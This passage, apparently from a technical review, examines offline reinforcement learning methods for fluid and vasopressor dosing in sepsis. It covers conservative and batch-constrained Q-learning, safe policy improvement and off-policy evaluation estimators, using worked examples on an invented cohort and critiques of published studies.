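$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal D(a\mid s)}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TD}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is the usual squared gap between $Q$ and its target, and $\mathcal D(a\mid s)$ is the share of each treatment in the records. The logarithm is close to the largest $Q$ in the state, and the term after it is the average $Q$ of the treatments clinicians gave, so the penalty is large when some other treatment has the highest value. Differentiating the penalty shows that it lowers $Q(s,a)$ when $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$ exceeds the treatment's share in the records, and raises it when the fraction is smaller than that share. If all 25 treatments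 start with equal values, the fraction is 4% for each. The penalty then lowers the value of a vasopressor option that makes up 0.25% of windows in the invented cohort and raises the value of a fluid-only option that makes up 19%.

The strength $\alpha$ sets how high a rare dose's estimated value must be before the policy will choose it. It doesn't give a cut-off in advance, so the team has to inspect the trained policy to see which doses it still chooses. The team also has to compare reward scales before reusing $\alpha$ from another study, because the squared error grows with the square of the reward scale and the penalty grows roughly in proportion to it. The same $\alpha$ therefore has a much weaker effect with rewards of ±100 than with rewards of ±1.

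**Safe policy improvement** leaves thinly recorded treatments as they were. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, copy the existing policy's probability for every pair with fewer than $n_\wedge$ records. All the remaining probability goes to the best of the well-recorded treatments:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\mu(a\mid s) & \text{if } N(s,a)<n_\wedge,\\[2pt] \sum_{b:\,N(s,b)\ge n_\wedge}\mu(b\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } Q \text{ among the rest},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

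The method comes with a proof that, for a large enough $n_\wedge$, the new policy is very probably no more than slightly worse than the old one. How large is large enough? For the simpler case in which every pair must qualify, they give the count

$$n_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\zeta$ the loss the team will tolerate, $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and treatments. With 700 states, 25 treatments, rewards of ±100, $\gamma=0.99$, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerated loss of 5 points (about 2.5 percentage points of mortality), the answer is about 16 billion windows for each pair. In practice, researchers tune the threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which develops the idea further, settled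 on 10 for its experiments. At such values, the method is a sensible precaution without a useful guarantee.

A policy that gives a drug as often as clinicians did can still give it to different patients. If clinicians gave norepinephrine to 2% of the patients in a state, they probably chose those with mottled skin or some other sign that the database doesn't record, whereas the policy would choose 2% at random. It is more sensible to have the policy make no recommendation about norepinephrine in that state and leave the decision to the clinician.

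Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can give a treatment with few records less often than the existing policy does, but never more often. The proof doesn't cover this variant, but it did better in most of their simulations. It looks riskier for vasopressors, because a few deaths among very sick patients would be enough to make it drop a dose entirely.

To compare the methods, suppose one state in the invented cohort has 171 windows. Clinicians chose the most common treatment in 68 of them and one low-dose norepinephrine option in 4.

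| Method | Deciding setting | What happens to the norepinephrine option |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | $n_{\min}$ | Removed at 5 or 20; available only below 4 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | $\tau$ | Available if $\tau$ is below 0.059 (4 ÷ 68) |
| Conservative Q-learning | $\alpha$ | Always available, with a value that falls as $\alpha$ rises |
| Safe policy improvement | $n_\wedge$ | At 10, given in 2.3% of windows, as clinicians did; at 4 or less, competes with the other treatments |

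There is little evidence about which restriction works best for vasopressors. A UCLA thesis, *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, compared conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning and a policy that simply copied clinicians' behaviour. All three policies gave more vasopressor when mean arterial pressure was lower, and the confidence intervals for their estimated values overlapped.

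### Adding separate fluid and vasopressor effects

Another approach tries to get more out of the same records. In a factored action space, the program estimates one effect for the fluid level $f$ and another for the vasopressor level $v$, and adds them:

$$Q(s,f,v)=q_F(s,f)+q_V(s,v).$$

With five dose levels each for fluid and vasopressor, the number of free values per state drops from 25 to 9. In the invented cohort, the program can then use 1,500 windows to estimate the effect of each vasopressor level, instead of the 300 at one fluid level. That is still only about two windows per state, so the method helps most when the program also shares information between similar states.

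*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the main earlier work on this idea in sepsis, gives conditions under which adding the effects of fluid and vasopressors introduces no bias. The patient's condition must divide into a part that responds only to fluid and a part that responds only to vasopressors, and the rewards and the policy must divide in the same way. The sum can be exact even when these conditions fail, but a team would need to know the true dynamics of the disease to confirm this.

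Both treatments raise blood pressure, so the conditions cannot hold exactly. Tang and colleagues argue that the error should be small because fluid and norepinephrine raise the pressure in different ways. That is reasonable for a patient whose circulation is full. However, the main worry about early norepinephrine is that it may harm patients who have had too little fluid, which means its effect depends on how much fluid they have had. An additive formula leaves out this dependence, which statisticians call an interaction.

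The invented numbers below show how much can go wrong. They are percentage-point changes in survival compared with giving neither treatment. The last two columns show what an additive model would learn from unlimited records.

| Treatment | True effect | Learned when clinicians used all four equally often | Learned when clinicians never gave a vasopressor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3.75 | 0 |
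| Fluid alone | +10 | +13.75 | +10 |
| Vasopressor alone | −10 | −6.25 | +5 |
| Both | +15 | +11.25 | +15 |

When all four options are equally common, the model recommends fluid alone and misses the benefit of the combination. In the last column, its estimates match every recorded treatment exactly, but it rates a harmful treatment as helpful. Comparing the estimates with the records cannot reveal this mistake, because the only wrong estimate is for the treatment missing from the records. Hospital data look more like the last column, since clinicians usually give fluid first.

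Tang and colleagues show that the additive model still finds the best option under some interactions, such as when both treatments help and the combination helps more than the sum of their separate effects. They warn against using the model when the interaction opposes the treatments' separate effects, and suggest adding an explicit interaction term or estimating each combination separately. They also warn that the model can generalise to dangerous combinations.

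In a sepsis simulator with three yes-or-no treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation), the additive model did better than the ordinary model with fewer than about 5,000 simulated patients. With more data the ordinary model eventually overtook it, because extra records reduce noise but not the additive model's bias. A second experiment, on 19,287 MIMIC-III patients, combined the additive model with batch-constrained Q-learning so that the policy could not recommend combinations that clinicians rarely used. The policy's estimated value was 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, against 90.3 for clinicians, which is not a clear gain. The ordinary model almost never advised more than 500 mL of fluid in four hours. The additive model did so more often, a useful change that brings it closer to what clinicians do for very sick patients.

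Combining the two methods this way makes sense because the additive model gives steadier estimates, and the restriction stops the policy from using them where nobody has tried the dose combination.

### Sepsis policies built with these methods

The system in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* gives clinicians a range of doses instead of choosing one. Its 2021 design used 21,189 MIMIC-III stays, 200 states and 30 treatments (five fluid levels combined with six vasopressor levels). The program relearned all the treatment values 100 times from random resamples of the patients. It then marked each treatment as accepted, rejected as significantly worse than the best one, or unobserved. If a dose has few records and mixed outcomes, its estimated value varies widely between resamples, so a clinician can see that the estimate is uncertain.

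The program rejected 69.9% of the treatments clinicians had given, at a stated confidence of 99%. Clinicians are unlikely to have been wrong that often. One reason for the high figure is that the test compared two sets of 100 resampled estimates. Running more resamples would make smaller differences significant without adding any patients. Resampling also cannot detect confounding, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

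The study found a bias against aggressive treatment in states that mix patients in shock with healthier ones, and none of the restrictions above would remove it. A vasopressor dose with 500 records would pass any of these thresholds and still look harmful, because the records come from the sickest patients.

The study's policy disagreed with clinicians less often on vasopressors than on fluids. The authors attribute part of this difference to the program being unable to recommend a vasopressor where clinicians never gave one, so the closer agreement is less reassuring.

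*Norepinephrine and vasopressin.* Zou and colleagues studied a later decision, in patients already on norepinephrine: how much to give, and whether to add vasopressin. They used MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database from many US hospitals, and chose the strength of the conservative penalty on validation data. These are some of their results:

| Norepinephrine options | Chosen $\alpha$ | Time steps with vasopressin advised |
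|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual practice | – | 38.8% |
| Three dose levels | 0.01 | 76.8% |
| Five dose levels | 0 | 96.3% |
| Ten dose levels | 0 | 92.3% |
| Ten dose levels, model with memory of earlier steps | 0.0001 | 100% |
| Changes of up to 0.1 µg/kg/min | 0.0001 | 12.4% |
| Changes of up to 0.2 µg/kg/min | 0 | 97.3% |

Small changes in how the team defined the norepinephrine options switched the policy from almost never recommending vasopressin to almost always recommending it. Guidelines reserve vasopressin for patients whose norepinephrine dose keeps rising, so advice to give it at every step departs greatly from them. With ten norepinephrine dose levels, the policy chose the same level as the clinicians 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% expected from choosing at random.

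Zou and colleagues removed the penalty for their main results. They estimated an improvement of 43.4 reward points per patient for the model with memory, compared with 6.8 for a model that chose doses on a continuous scale. Without the penalty, it is hard to tell how much of that gain is extrapolation error. A team that picks $\alpha$ by the highest estimated value will probably choose a weak penalty, because the penalty works by lowering estimates.

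*Geometric pessimism.* Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measures support by distance instead of counting. For each recorded state–action pair, the method finds the average distance $\tilde U$ to the ten most similar pairs. The 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours get no penalty. For the rest, the method reduces the reward according to how isolated the pair is:

$$r'=r-\lambda\,\max(0,U),\qquad U=\frac{\tilde U-\text{30th percentile of }\tilde U}{\text{typical deviation from that percentile}},$$

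with $\lambda$ rising as the pair becomes more isolated. The percentile and the base level of $\lambda$ decide how much a rare vasopressor dose loses. Wanjari added this penalty to implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that already avoids asking for the value of unrecorded treatments, and tested both versions on MIMIC-III with the usual 25 actions.

With the penalty, the policy's agreement with clinicians fell from 68.7% to 64.2%, and the average difference between its vasopressor doses and theirs rose from 0.496 to 0.572. Agreement in the last few windows of a stay rose from 75.0% to 86.4%. By the model's own estimate, its choices went from slightly worse than the clinicians' (−0.017) to slightly better (+0.014). Wanjari interprets this as safe improvement, but a model's estimate of its own choices is weak evidence, and extrapolation error would also raise this estimate. The method also penalises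 unusual patients whatever treatment they received, because the distance combines the patient's state with the treatment. For a patient in severe shock with few close matches, the penalty lowers the reward for every option, so it does little to separate a well-supported dose from a poorly supported one.

*Language models with a fixed treatment list.* Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices and restricted its output to the 25 standard treatments. For each decision, the system draws eight candidates from the language model, and a separate value model picks the best, preferring candidates on which its two internal estimates agree. The probability of a final choice has an exact formula,

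$$\pi(a\mid s)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N,$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $F(a)$ is the total probability the language model gives to treatments ranked no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ leaves out $a$ itself. If the language model gives a vasopressor dose a 1% chance and the value model ranks it first, the final policy chooses it with probability $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%. The number of candidates therefore limits how far the system can promote a rare dose.

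Pei and colleagues trained a policy on 4,043 MIMIC-III patients and tested it on 500. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, they estimated a gain over clinicians of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Taken literally, this would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 per 100 died, but they warn against interpreting the gain as a change in mortality. The effective sample size was only 1.9 patients. Among 571 patients at a second hospital, in Beijing, the estimated gain was 0.058 and the interval included zero.

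Choosing among the language model's candidates kept the policy closer to clinical practice than letting the value model pick from all 25 treatments. The team capped 47% of the importance weights for individual windows, compared with 92% for the unrestricted choice. But a small neural network trained to copy clinicians worked about as well as the language model. The language model can also give some probability to a dose that no similar patient received, so using a fixed list of 25 treatments does not remove the need to count how many similar patients in the records received each one.

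### What the restriction gives up

A restricted policy is easier to check because more patients received the treatment it recommends, but it cannot reveal that an underused treatment helps. Suppose early norepinephrine would cut mortality from 20% to 15% in the state where clinicians gave it in 4 of 171 windows. With a threshold of 20 windows, the policy will never recommend it there, however large the benefit. The policy's estimated value may still be precise and favourable, because the estimate covers only the treatments that remain.

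This loss is smaller than it first appears, because four windows could never have shown a fall from 20% to 15%. Detecting one takes roughly 900 patients on each treatment, even in a randomised comparison (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). An unrestricted policy might correctly recommend norepinephrine in that state, but the recommendation would depend on how at most four patients happened to fare. Komorowski's group wanted a system that departs from existing habits, and a restricted policy can still do that where clinicians disagree with each other and each option has plenty of records. For sepsis, those are mostly decisions about fluid.

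The usual way of choosing settings can unintentionally tighten the restriction, because requiring a minimum effective sample size favours policies that agree with clinicians. Tang and colleagues tried eight values of $\tau$ from 0 to 0.999 and kept the policy with the highest estimated value among those with an effective sample size of at least 200. That policy had $\tau=0.5$, so a treatment had to be more than half as common as the most common one in that state. Few vasopressor doses outside severe shock would meet that threshold.

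If a hospital adopts a policy that drops a rare vasopressor dose, its next set of records will also contain even fewer examples of that dose. Laroche and colleagues note that when a team retrains repeatedly on new records, it may be better to keep uncertain options in use. Their main method does this by choosing each uncertain option as often as clinicians did.

A team can show the downside of the restriction by publishing a list of the vasopressor options that the restriction removed in each state, with the number of patients who received each one. It should also retrain the policy with a looser and a stricter setting. If advice to start norepinephrine appears at $\tau=0.01$ and disappears at $\tau=0.05$, clinicians chose that treatment less than a twentieth as often as their most common one.

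## Estimating a policy's value when few patients match it

A team has to estimate how patients would fare under its policy using records of patients whom clinicians treated as they saw fit. Some methods reweight these patients until they resemble patients treated under the policy. Others predict the policy's results with a regression model, and some do both. When few patients received the recommended treatment, reweighting usually gives a visibly imprecise estimate, while regression can give one that looks precise even if no patient received that treatment.

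### Importance sampling for a sequence of treatments

Take a patient whose record $H$ covers $L$ windows, with states $s_0,s_1,\dots$, treatments $a_0,a_1,\dots$ and a total reward $R(H)$. Under the behaviour policy $\mu$, the probability of this record is

$$P_\mu(H)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{L-1}\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Under the new policy $\pi$, the formula is the same with $\pi$ in place of $\mu$. The starting state and the transition probabilities do not depend on who chose the treatment, so they cancel in the ratio:

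$$w(H)=\frac{P_\pi(H)}{P_\mu(H)}=\prod_{t=0}^{L-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

A patient's importance weight is the probability of their treatments under the policy divided by the probability under the clinicians. A patient whose treatments were three times as likely under the policy counts as three patients. If the policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, a patient who received a different treatment in even one time window gets a weight of zero.

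Weighting the rewards this way recovers the value of the policy, because

$$\sum_H P_\mu(H)\,w(H)\,R(H)=\sum_H P_\pi(H)\,R(H)=V(\pi).$$

With $n$ recorded patients, the importance sampling estimate is the average of $w_iR_i$. It is correct on average if the records cover the policy and the state includes every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. However, it can vary enormously from sample to sample. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

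$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iR_i,\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weighted version has a small bias that disappears as the number of patients grows, but its estimates vary much less and always stay within the range of the recorded outcomes.

A step-wise version weights each reward using only the treatments given up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive along the way. In sepsis, the usual reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the patient survived, so its weight is still the product of every ratio in the stay.

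The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all $n$ weights are equal, the effective sample size is $n$. If 99 patients have a weight of 0.5 and one patient, who received a rare vasopressor dose, has a weight of 50, it is about 4. That one patient accounts for about half of the total weight, so estimated mortality would change by about 50 percentage points depending on whether the patient lived or died.

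### Thirteen patients out of 400

Suppose 400 held-out patients in the invented cohort enter the same, fairly common state, in which blood pressure is slightly low. Clinicians start a vasopressor in 5% of them and, once it is running, continue it 80% of the time in each of the next two windows. The policy gives every patient a vasopressor in all three windows, then does whatever clinicians do.

The share of patients whose treatment matches the policy is $0.05\times0.8\times0.8=0.032$, or about 13 of the 400. Each has a weight of $1/0.032=31.25$, and everyone else has a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is also about 13.

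If mortality among patients treated this way is 30%, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{13}}\approx\pm0.25,$$

or 25 percentage points either way. This formula is crude for such a small group, but an exact method does no better: with 4 deaths among 13 patients, it gives an interval from 9% to 61%. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, a team would need about 323 matching patients, and therefore about 10,000 held-out patients in this one state. The whole invented cohort has 10,000 stays.

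The example also shows why most researchers prefer the weighted version. By chance, 16 patients might match instead of 13. If five of them died, weighted importance sampling would estimate mortality at 5 in 16, or 31%. The unweighted version would give $5\times31.25/400$, or 39%, because the 16 matches count as $16\times31.25=500$ patients but the estimate still divides by 400.

Thirteen is also a generous count, because the policy in this example accepts any vasopressor dose and any amount of fluid. If the policy also required a particular one of five fluid levels in each window, and clinicians used all five equally often, the expected number of matching patients would be 13/125, or about 0.1.

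### Rare treatments and missing treatments

A rare treatment makes the estimate noisy. If clinicians start a vasopressor in a fraction $\mu$ of patients and the policy always starts one, about $n\mu$ patients match the policy, each with a weight of $1/\mu$. Of the 400 patients, 20 match on the first decision when $\mu$ is 5%, each with a weight of 20, but only four match when $\mu$ is 1%, each with a weight of 100. The estimate is still right on average, and the interval is wide enough to reflect the noise. More patients of the same kind would narrow it.

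If clinicians never gave the treatment, the estimate is biased. The derivation above quietly assumed that every record possible under the policy was also possible under the clinicians. Without that assumption, the average of the weighted rewards is

$$V(\pi)-\sum_{H:\,P_\mu(H)=0}P_\pi(H)\,R(H),$$

which leaves out every patient who would have received the missing treatment.

Suppose another state has 400 held-out patients, none of whom received a vasopressor. The policy would start norepinephrine in half of these patients and treat the rest as clinicians do. Every recorded patient then has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 400, the maximum possible. If 20% of these patients died, weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's mortality at 20%, with an interval of about 4 percentage points either way.

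The policy's true mortality is 15% if norepinephrine would produce a mortality of 10% in these patients, and 30% if it would produce 40%. The estimate is 20% in both cases, with the same interval, and adding patients only narrows that interval. Without further assumptions, the records support only a range of possible values for mortality in the missing half.

In this example, the weights average 0.5 instead of 1 because half of what the policy would do never appears in the records. Weighted importance sampling hides this shortfall by dividing by the sum of the weights, so a team should report the average weight before normalising. However, a low average does not distinguish a missing treatment from a rare one, because with long stays, most of the expected average can come from a handful of huge weights that a particular sample lacks.

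Gottesman and colleagues ran into both problems in 2018, using 19,275 MIMIC-III patients. They split the patients into training and test sets 50 times, each time learning a policy from the training set and evaluating it on the remaining 20%. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. They called this count the effective sample size, although the formula above would give 25 only if those 25 weights were equal, and less otherwise.

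Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 windows compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for treatment to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude on a scale from −100 to 100.

Under one of the weighted methods, the policy that scored best was never to give anyone fluid or vasopressors. Only patients who received neither treatment during their stay could match this policy, and they were mostly less sick. In principle, the weights correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients many times over, but there were too few of those patients for the correction to work.

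### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the need for patients who match the policy from start to finish. It trains a regression model to predict the total reward that follows each state–action pair, assuming that clinicians follow the policy from then on. The model starts with $\hat Q_0=0$ and is refitted repeatedly:

$$\hat Q_{k+1}=\underset{f}{\arg\min}\sum_{i,t}\Bigl[f(s_{it},a_{it})-r_{it}-\gamma\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s_{i,t+1})\,\hat Q_k(s_{i,t+1},a)\Bigr]^2.$$

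On the first pass, the model learns to predict the outcome from the last window of each stay. Each later pass carries the prediction back by one window, so a 12-window stay needs 12 passes. The policy's estimated value is then the average prediction for the patients' first windows:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{FQE}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_{i0})\,\hat Q(s_{i0},a).$$

The update resembles Q-learning, but it averages the next action values using the policy's probabilities instead of taking their maximum. It has no weights that can become extremely large, and it uses every window. In the invented cohort, the model can learn from all 6,000 vasopressor windows, including those from patients whose care differed from the policy an hour later. Spear and colleagues note that AI researchers have come to favour this method, partly because it had low error in large simulation studies.

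The formula uses $\hat Q(s,a)$ wherever the policy would give treatment $a$, and the model always returns a number, even if no similar patient received that treatment. Suppose that 4,000 patients in the invented cohort had a mean arterial pressure below 60 mm Hg. Half of them received norepinephrine, and 35% of that half died, compared with 40% of the other half. The remaining 6,000 patients had higher pressures. None received norepinephrine, and 20% of them died.

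A simple regression with one term for blood pressure and one for norepinephrine estimates that the drug lowers mortality by 5 points, so it predicts 15% mortality if the 6,000 stabler patients had received it. Because thousands of patients contributed to each term, the 95% interval runs only from about 12% to 18%. If norepinephrine would actually have raised mortality in these patients to 25%, the true value is about 7 points above the top of the interval.

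Refitting the model on random resamples of the patients doesn't reveal the error, because each new model has the same two terms and extends the same effect to the same untreated patients. The resulting interval measures how much the prediction varies between samples of patients, and is little evidence of whether the drug works in groups where nobody received it. A set of similar neural networks may also all make the same mistake.

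### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from the regression's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\bigl(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the predicted value of the policy for patient $i$. The term in round brackets is the model's error for the treatment that the patient actually received. For a whole stay, the same correction applies in each window:

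$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\hat V(s_{i0})+\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i\tilde w_{it}\Bigl[r_{it}+\gamma\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{it},a_{it})\Bigr],$$

with $\tilde w_{it}$ the patient's weight up to window $t$, divided by the sum of all patients' weights.

The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data and adequate coverage, its estimate is right if either the weights or the regression is right. If the regression predicts outcomes well, the large weights multiply only small errors, so the estimate varies less.

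Suppose the regression predicts 20% mortality for the three-window vasopressor course above, and 4 of the 13 matching patients died. The correction adds 11 points, bringing the estimate to 31%. But the correction comes from 13 patients, so it is about as imprecise as the weighted estimate was. In the state where nobody received norepinephrine, there are no outcomes to correct the regression's prediction for that treatment, so the estimate is the uncorrected prediction.

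The 2026 language-model study by Pei and colleagues shows how much the methods' estimates can differ. They evaluated each policy on the same test patients, scoring death as −1 and survival as 1, so every policy's true value must lie between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Fitted Q evaluation (95% interval) | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.567 (0.553 to 0.581) | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 500 |
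| Random choice among 25 treatments | 0.395 (0.379 to 0.411) | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 1.0 |
| Value network in the style of the AI Clinician | 0.646 (0.639 to 0.654) | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 1.0 |
| Language model without sepsis training | 0.308 (0.290 to 0.328) | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 2.1 |
| Language model with value-guided choice | 0.685 (0.676 to 0.695) | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 1.9 |

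The doubly robust value for random treatment is impossible, so the reader can at least tell that something has gone wrong. Fitted Q evaluation gives the same policy a plausible value with a very narrow interval. Taken at face value, this estimate means that random doses of fluid and vasopressor would produce a mortality of about 28%, plus or minus one percentage point. No hospital has ever treated patients this way, so the precision can't come from observed outcomes of random dosing.

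Any team can check the estimates in the clinicians' row, because the average reward under the clinicians' own policy can be calculated from the records. With 15.2% mortality and just under ten decisions per patient, the recorded rewards average roughly 0.64. The fitted Q interval for that policy lies entirely below 0.64. If the regression is off by about 0.07 for treatments that clinicians gave, it could easily be off by more for treatments they rarely gave, and the intervals don't account for this error.

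The last row is harder to interpret. Both methods favour the policy and both intervals are fairly narrow, but one patient accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues regard agreement between the methods as more informative than either result alone, since weighting and regression fail in different ways. That is reasonable, but here the doubly robust estimate starts from the same regression and has very little independent evidence to correct it. The researchers also kept the fitted models fixed when they resampled patients, so the intervals omit the uncertainty from training the models.

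Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar in 2018. A doubly robust method suggested that their learned policy was better than the clinicians' care, but when they used weights without a regression model, the intervals widened and the apparent advantage disappeared. The regression model alone gave the learned policy a value of about 70, on a scale where 50 meant that no patient with an average length of stay would die.

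Researchers can rarely test these methods on hospital data because nobody knows the true value of a new policy. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) made such a test possible by dividing sepsis patients into two groups. They estimated how clinicians had treated one group, then used the other group's records to predict the value of treating patients that way. They could then compare the prediction with the first group's real outcomes.

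In one version of the test, they split the patients at random, so clinicians had treated the two groups almost identically. In another, one group contained half of the patients who had never received a vasopressor and the other contained everyone else. These are the average squared errors, where lower is better:

| Method | Random split | Split by vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, with a nearest-neighbour behaviour model | 2.48 | 2.04 |
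| Weighting, with a neural-network behaviour model | 4.04 | 4.65 |
| Regression alone | 0.18 | 3.87 |
| Doubly robust, with a nearest-neighbour behaviour model | 2.04 | 3.90 |

Regression was by far the best method when treatment was the same in both groups. When vasopressor use differed, its error rose more than twentyfold, and the doubly robust estimate was no better. Some of that error probably arose because patients who never needed a vasopressor were less sick, not only because their treatment differed. Even so, the second comparison is the relevant one for a policy that changes who gets vasopressors, and a method's accuracy on similar policies is weak evidence that it will be accurate there.

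*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposes an estimator that compares the model's current prediction with the average of its earlier ones, and proves that it can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimator. Another approach weights individual state–action pairs by how often each policy would reach them, which avoids multiplying a dozen ratios together. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a correction for such weights that reduced the average error in a policy's value from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of non-medical benchmark tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on another. These methods may make better use of a few vasopressor records, but they cannot supply evidence about a treatment that no similar patient received.

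### Estimating how clinicians behaved

Every weight has the estimated behaviour policy in its denominator, so the estimate needs to be calibrated. For example, clinicians should have started a vasopressor in about 5% of the windows where the model estimated a 5% chance of a start. A model can predict the most common treatment very well and still be badly calibrated for rare ones.

Small errors in a treatment's estimated probability distort the weight most when the treatment is rare. If the true probability is 60% and the model estimates 56%, the weight is 7% too large. If the true probability is 5% and the model estimates 1%, the same four-point error makes the weight five times too large. Errors also compound over a stay. A model that underestimates the probability of each recorded treatment by a tenth makes the weight for a 12-window stay 3.5 times too large.

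Raghu and colleagues found that an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the policy's estimated value by more than 50% in a simple simulated navigation task with 15 steps.

They then compared four types of behaviour model on sepsis patients, including a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which estimates the probabilities from what clinicians did for the most similar patients. They measured the share of probability that each model assigned to the wrong treatments. For the least sick patients, it was 21% with the neural network and 13% with nearest neighbours. For the sickest, who are the most likely to need vasopressors, it was 43% with the neural network and 20% with nearest neighbours.

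The comparison is somewhat biased towards nearest neighbours, because Raghu and colleagues also used similar patients from a separate set to define the correct probabilities. But the nearest-neighbour model also gave the more accurate weighted estimates when they tested against real outcomes, and that test doesn't depend on how they defined the correct probabilities.

For vasopressors, the behaviour model must also account for whether the drug is already running. In the 400-patient example, the correct probabilities are 5% for starting and 80% for each continuation. A model that omits the previous dose might predict 15% in every window. It could be well calibrated on average but still give each matching patient a weight of about 296 instead of 31. A team should therefore check calibration separately for starting and continuing the drug, and by severity.

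Researchers disagree about which patients to use for fitting the model. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits and calibrates it on 80% of the sepsis patients, evaluates policies on the other 20%, and repeats the process with 50 different splits. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that fitting the behaviour policy to the same data used for evaluation often gave more accurate value estimates. These could even be more accurate than estimates using the true behaviour policy, because the fitted policy corrects for chance variation in treatment. If clinicians happened to start a vasopressor in 26 of the 400 patients instead of the expected 20, weights based on the true 5% would count the treated patients 30% too heavily, and using the observed 6.5% would correct this.

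That argument holds for simple models but is risky for flexible ones. Spear and colleagues trained a standard decision-tree model to predict which of the 25 treatments clinicians gave. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 on its training patients and 0.47 on new ones. Such a model nearly memorises its training patients' treatments, so it gives each recorded treatment a probability close to 1, and rare treatments lose the large weights they should have. Unless the behaviour model is very simple, fitting it on a separate set of patients is safer.

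### Checking that the weights balance the patients

If the behaviour model is right and the records contain every relevant factor, weighting should make patients who received different treatments similar on average. For example, patients on vasopressors have lower blood pressure and higher lactate than the others before weighting, but the averages should be close afterwards. Statisticians call this covariate balance and check it routinely in observational studies, but Spear and colleagues found that researchers in offline reinforcement learning rarely check it.

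They applied the check to the MIMIC sepsis data, with the usual 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour windows. For every pair of treatment sequences, they compared the weighted averages of each patient characteristic:

$$\frac{|\hat\mu_{a'}-\hat\mu_{a''}|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{a'}/n+\hat\sigma^2_{a''}/n}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the weighted mean and variance for each sequence. They looked for values below 0.25, a common threshold, and also asked whether weighting improved balance at all.

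The weights failed to meet the threshold of 0.25, but that result is not very informative. The threshold comes from studies that divide by the standard deviation, whereas this formula divides by the much smaller standard error, so even a perfectly randomised comparison would usually score above 0.25. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not apply here.

The second test gives a better idea of how quickly the weights stop working. These are the numbers of windows, counted from the start of the stay, in which weighting improved the typical characteristic:

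| Treatments and maximum length of stay | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations, 18 windows | 3 | 2 |
| 25 combinations, cut to 8 windows | 3 | 3 |
| Five fluid levels only, 18 windows | 5 | 4 |
| Five fluid levels only, cut to 5 windows | 5 | 5 |

Beyond those windows, weighting made the groups less alike than they were before. Some weights became so large that the computer could not store the results. Dropping vasopressors from the treatment options doubled the number of usable windows for the test patients, although part of the improvement may have come from a behaviour model that predicted fluid levels more accurately.

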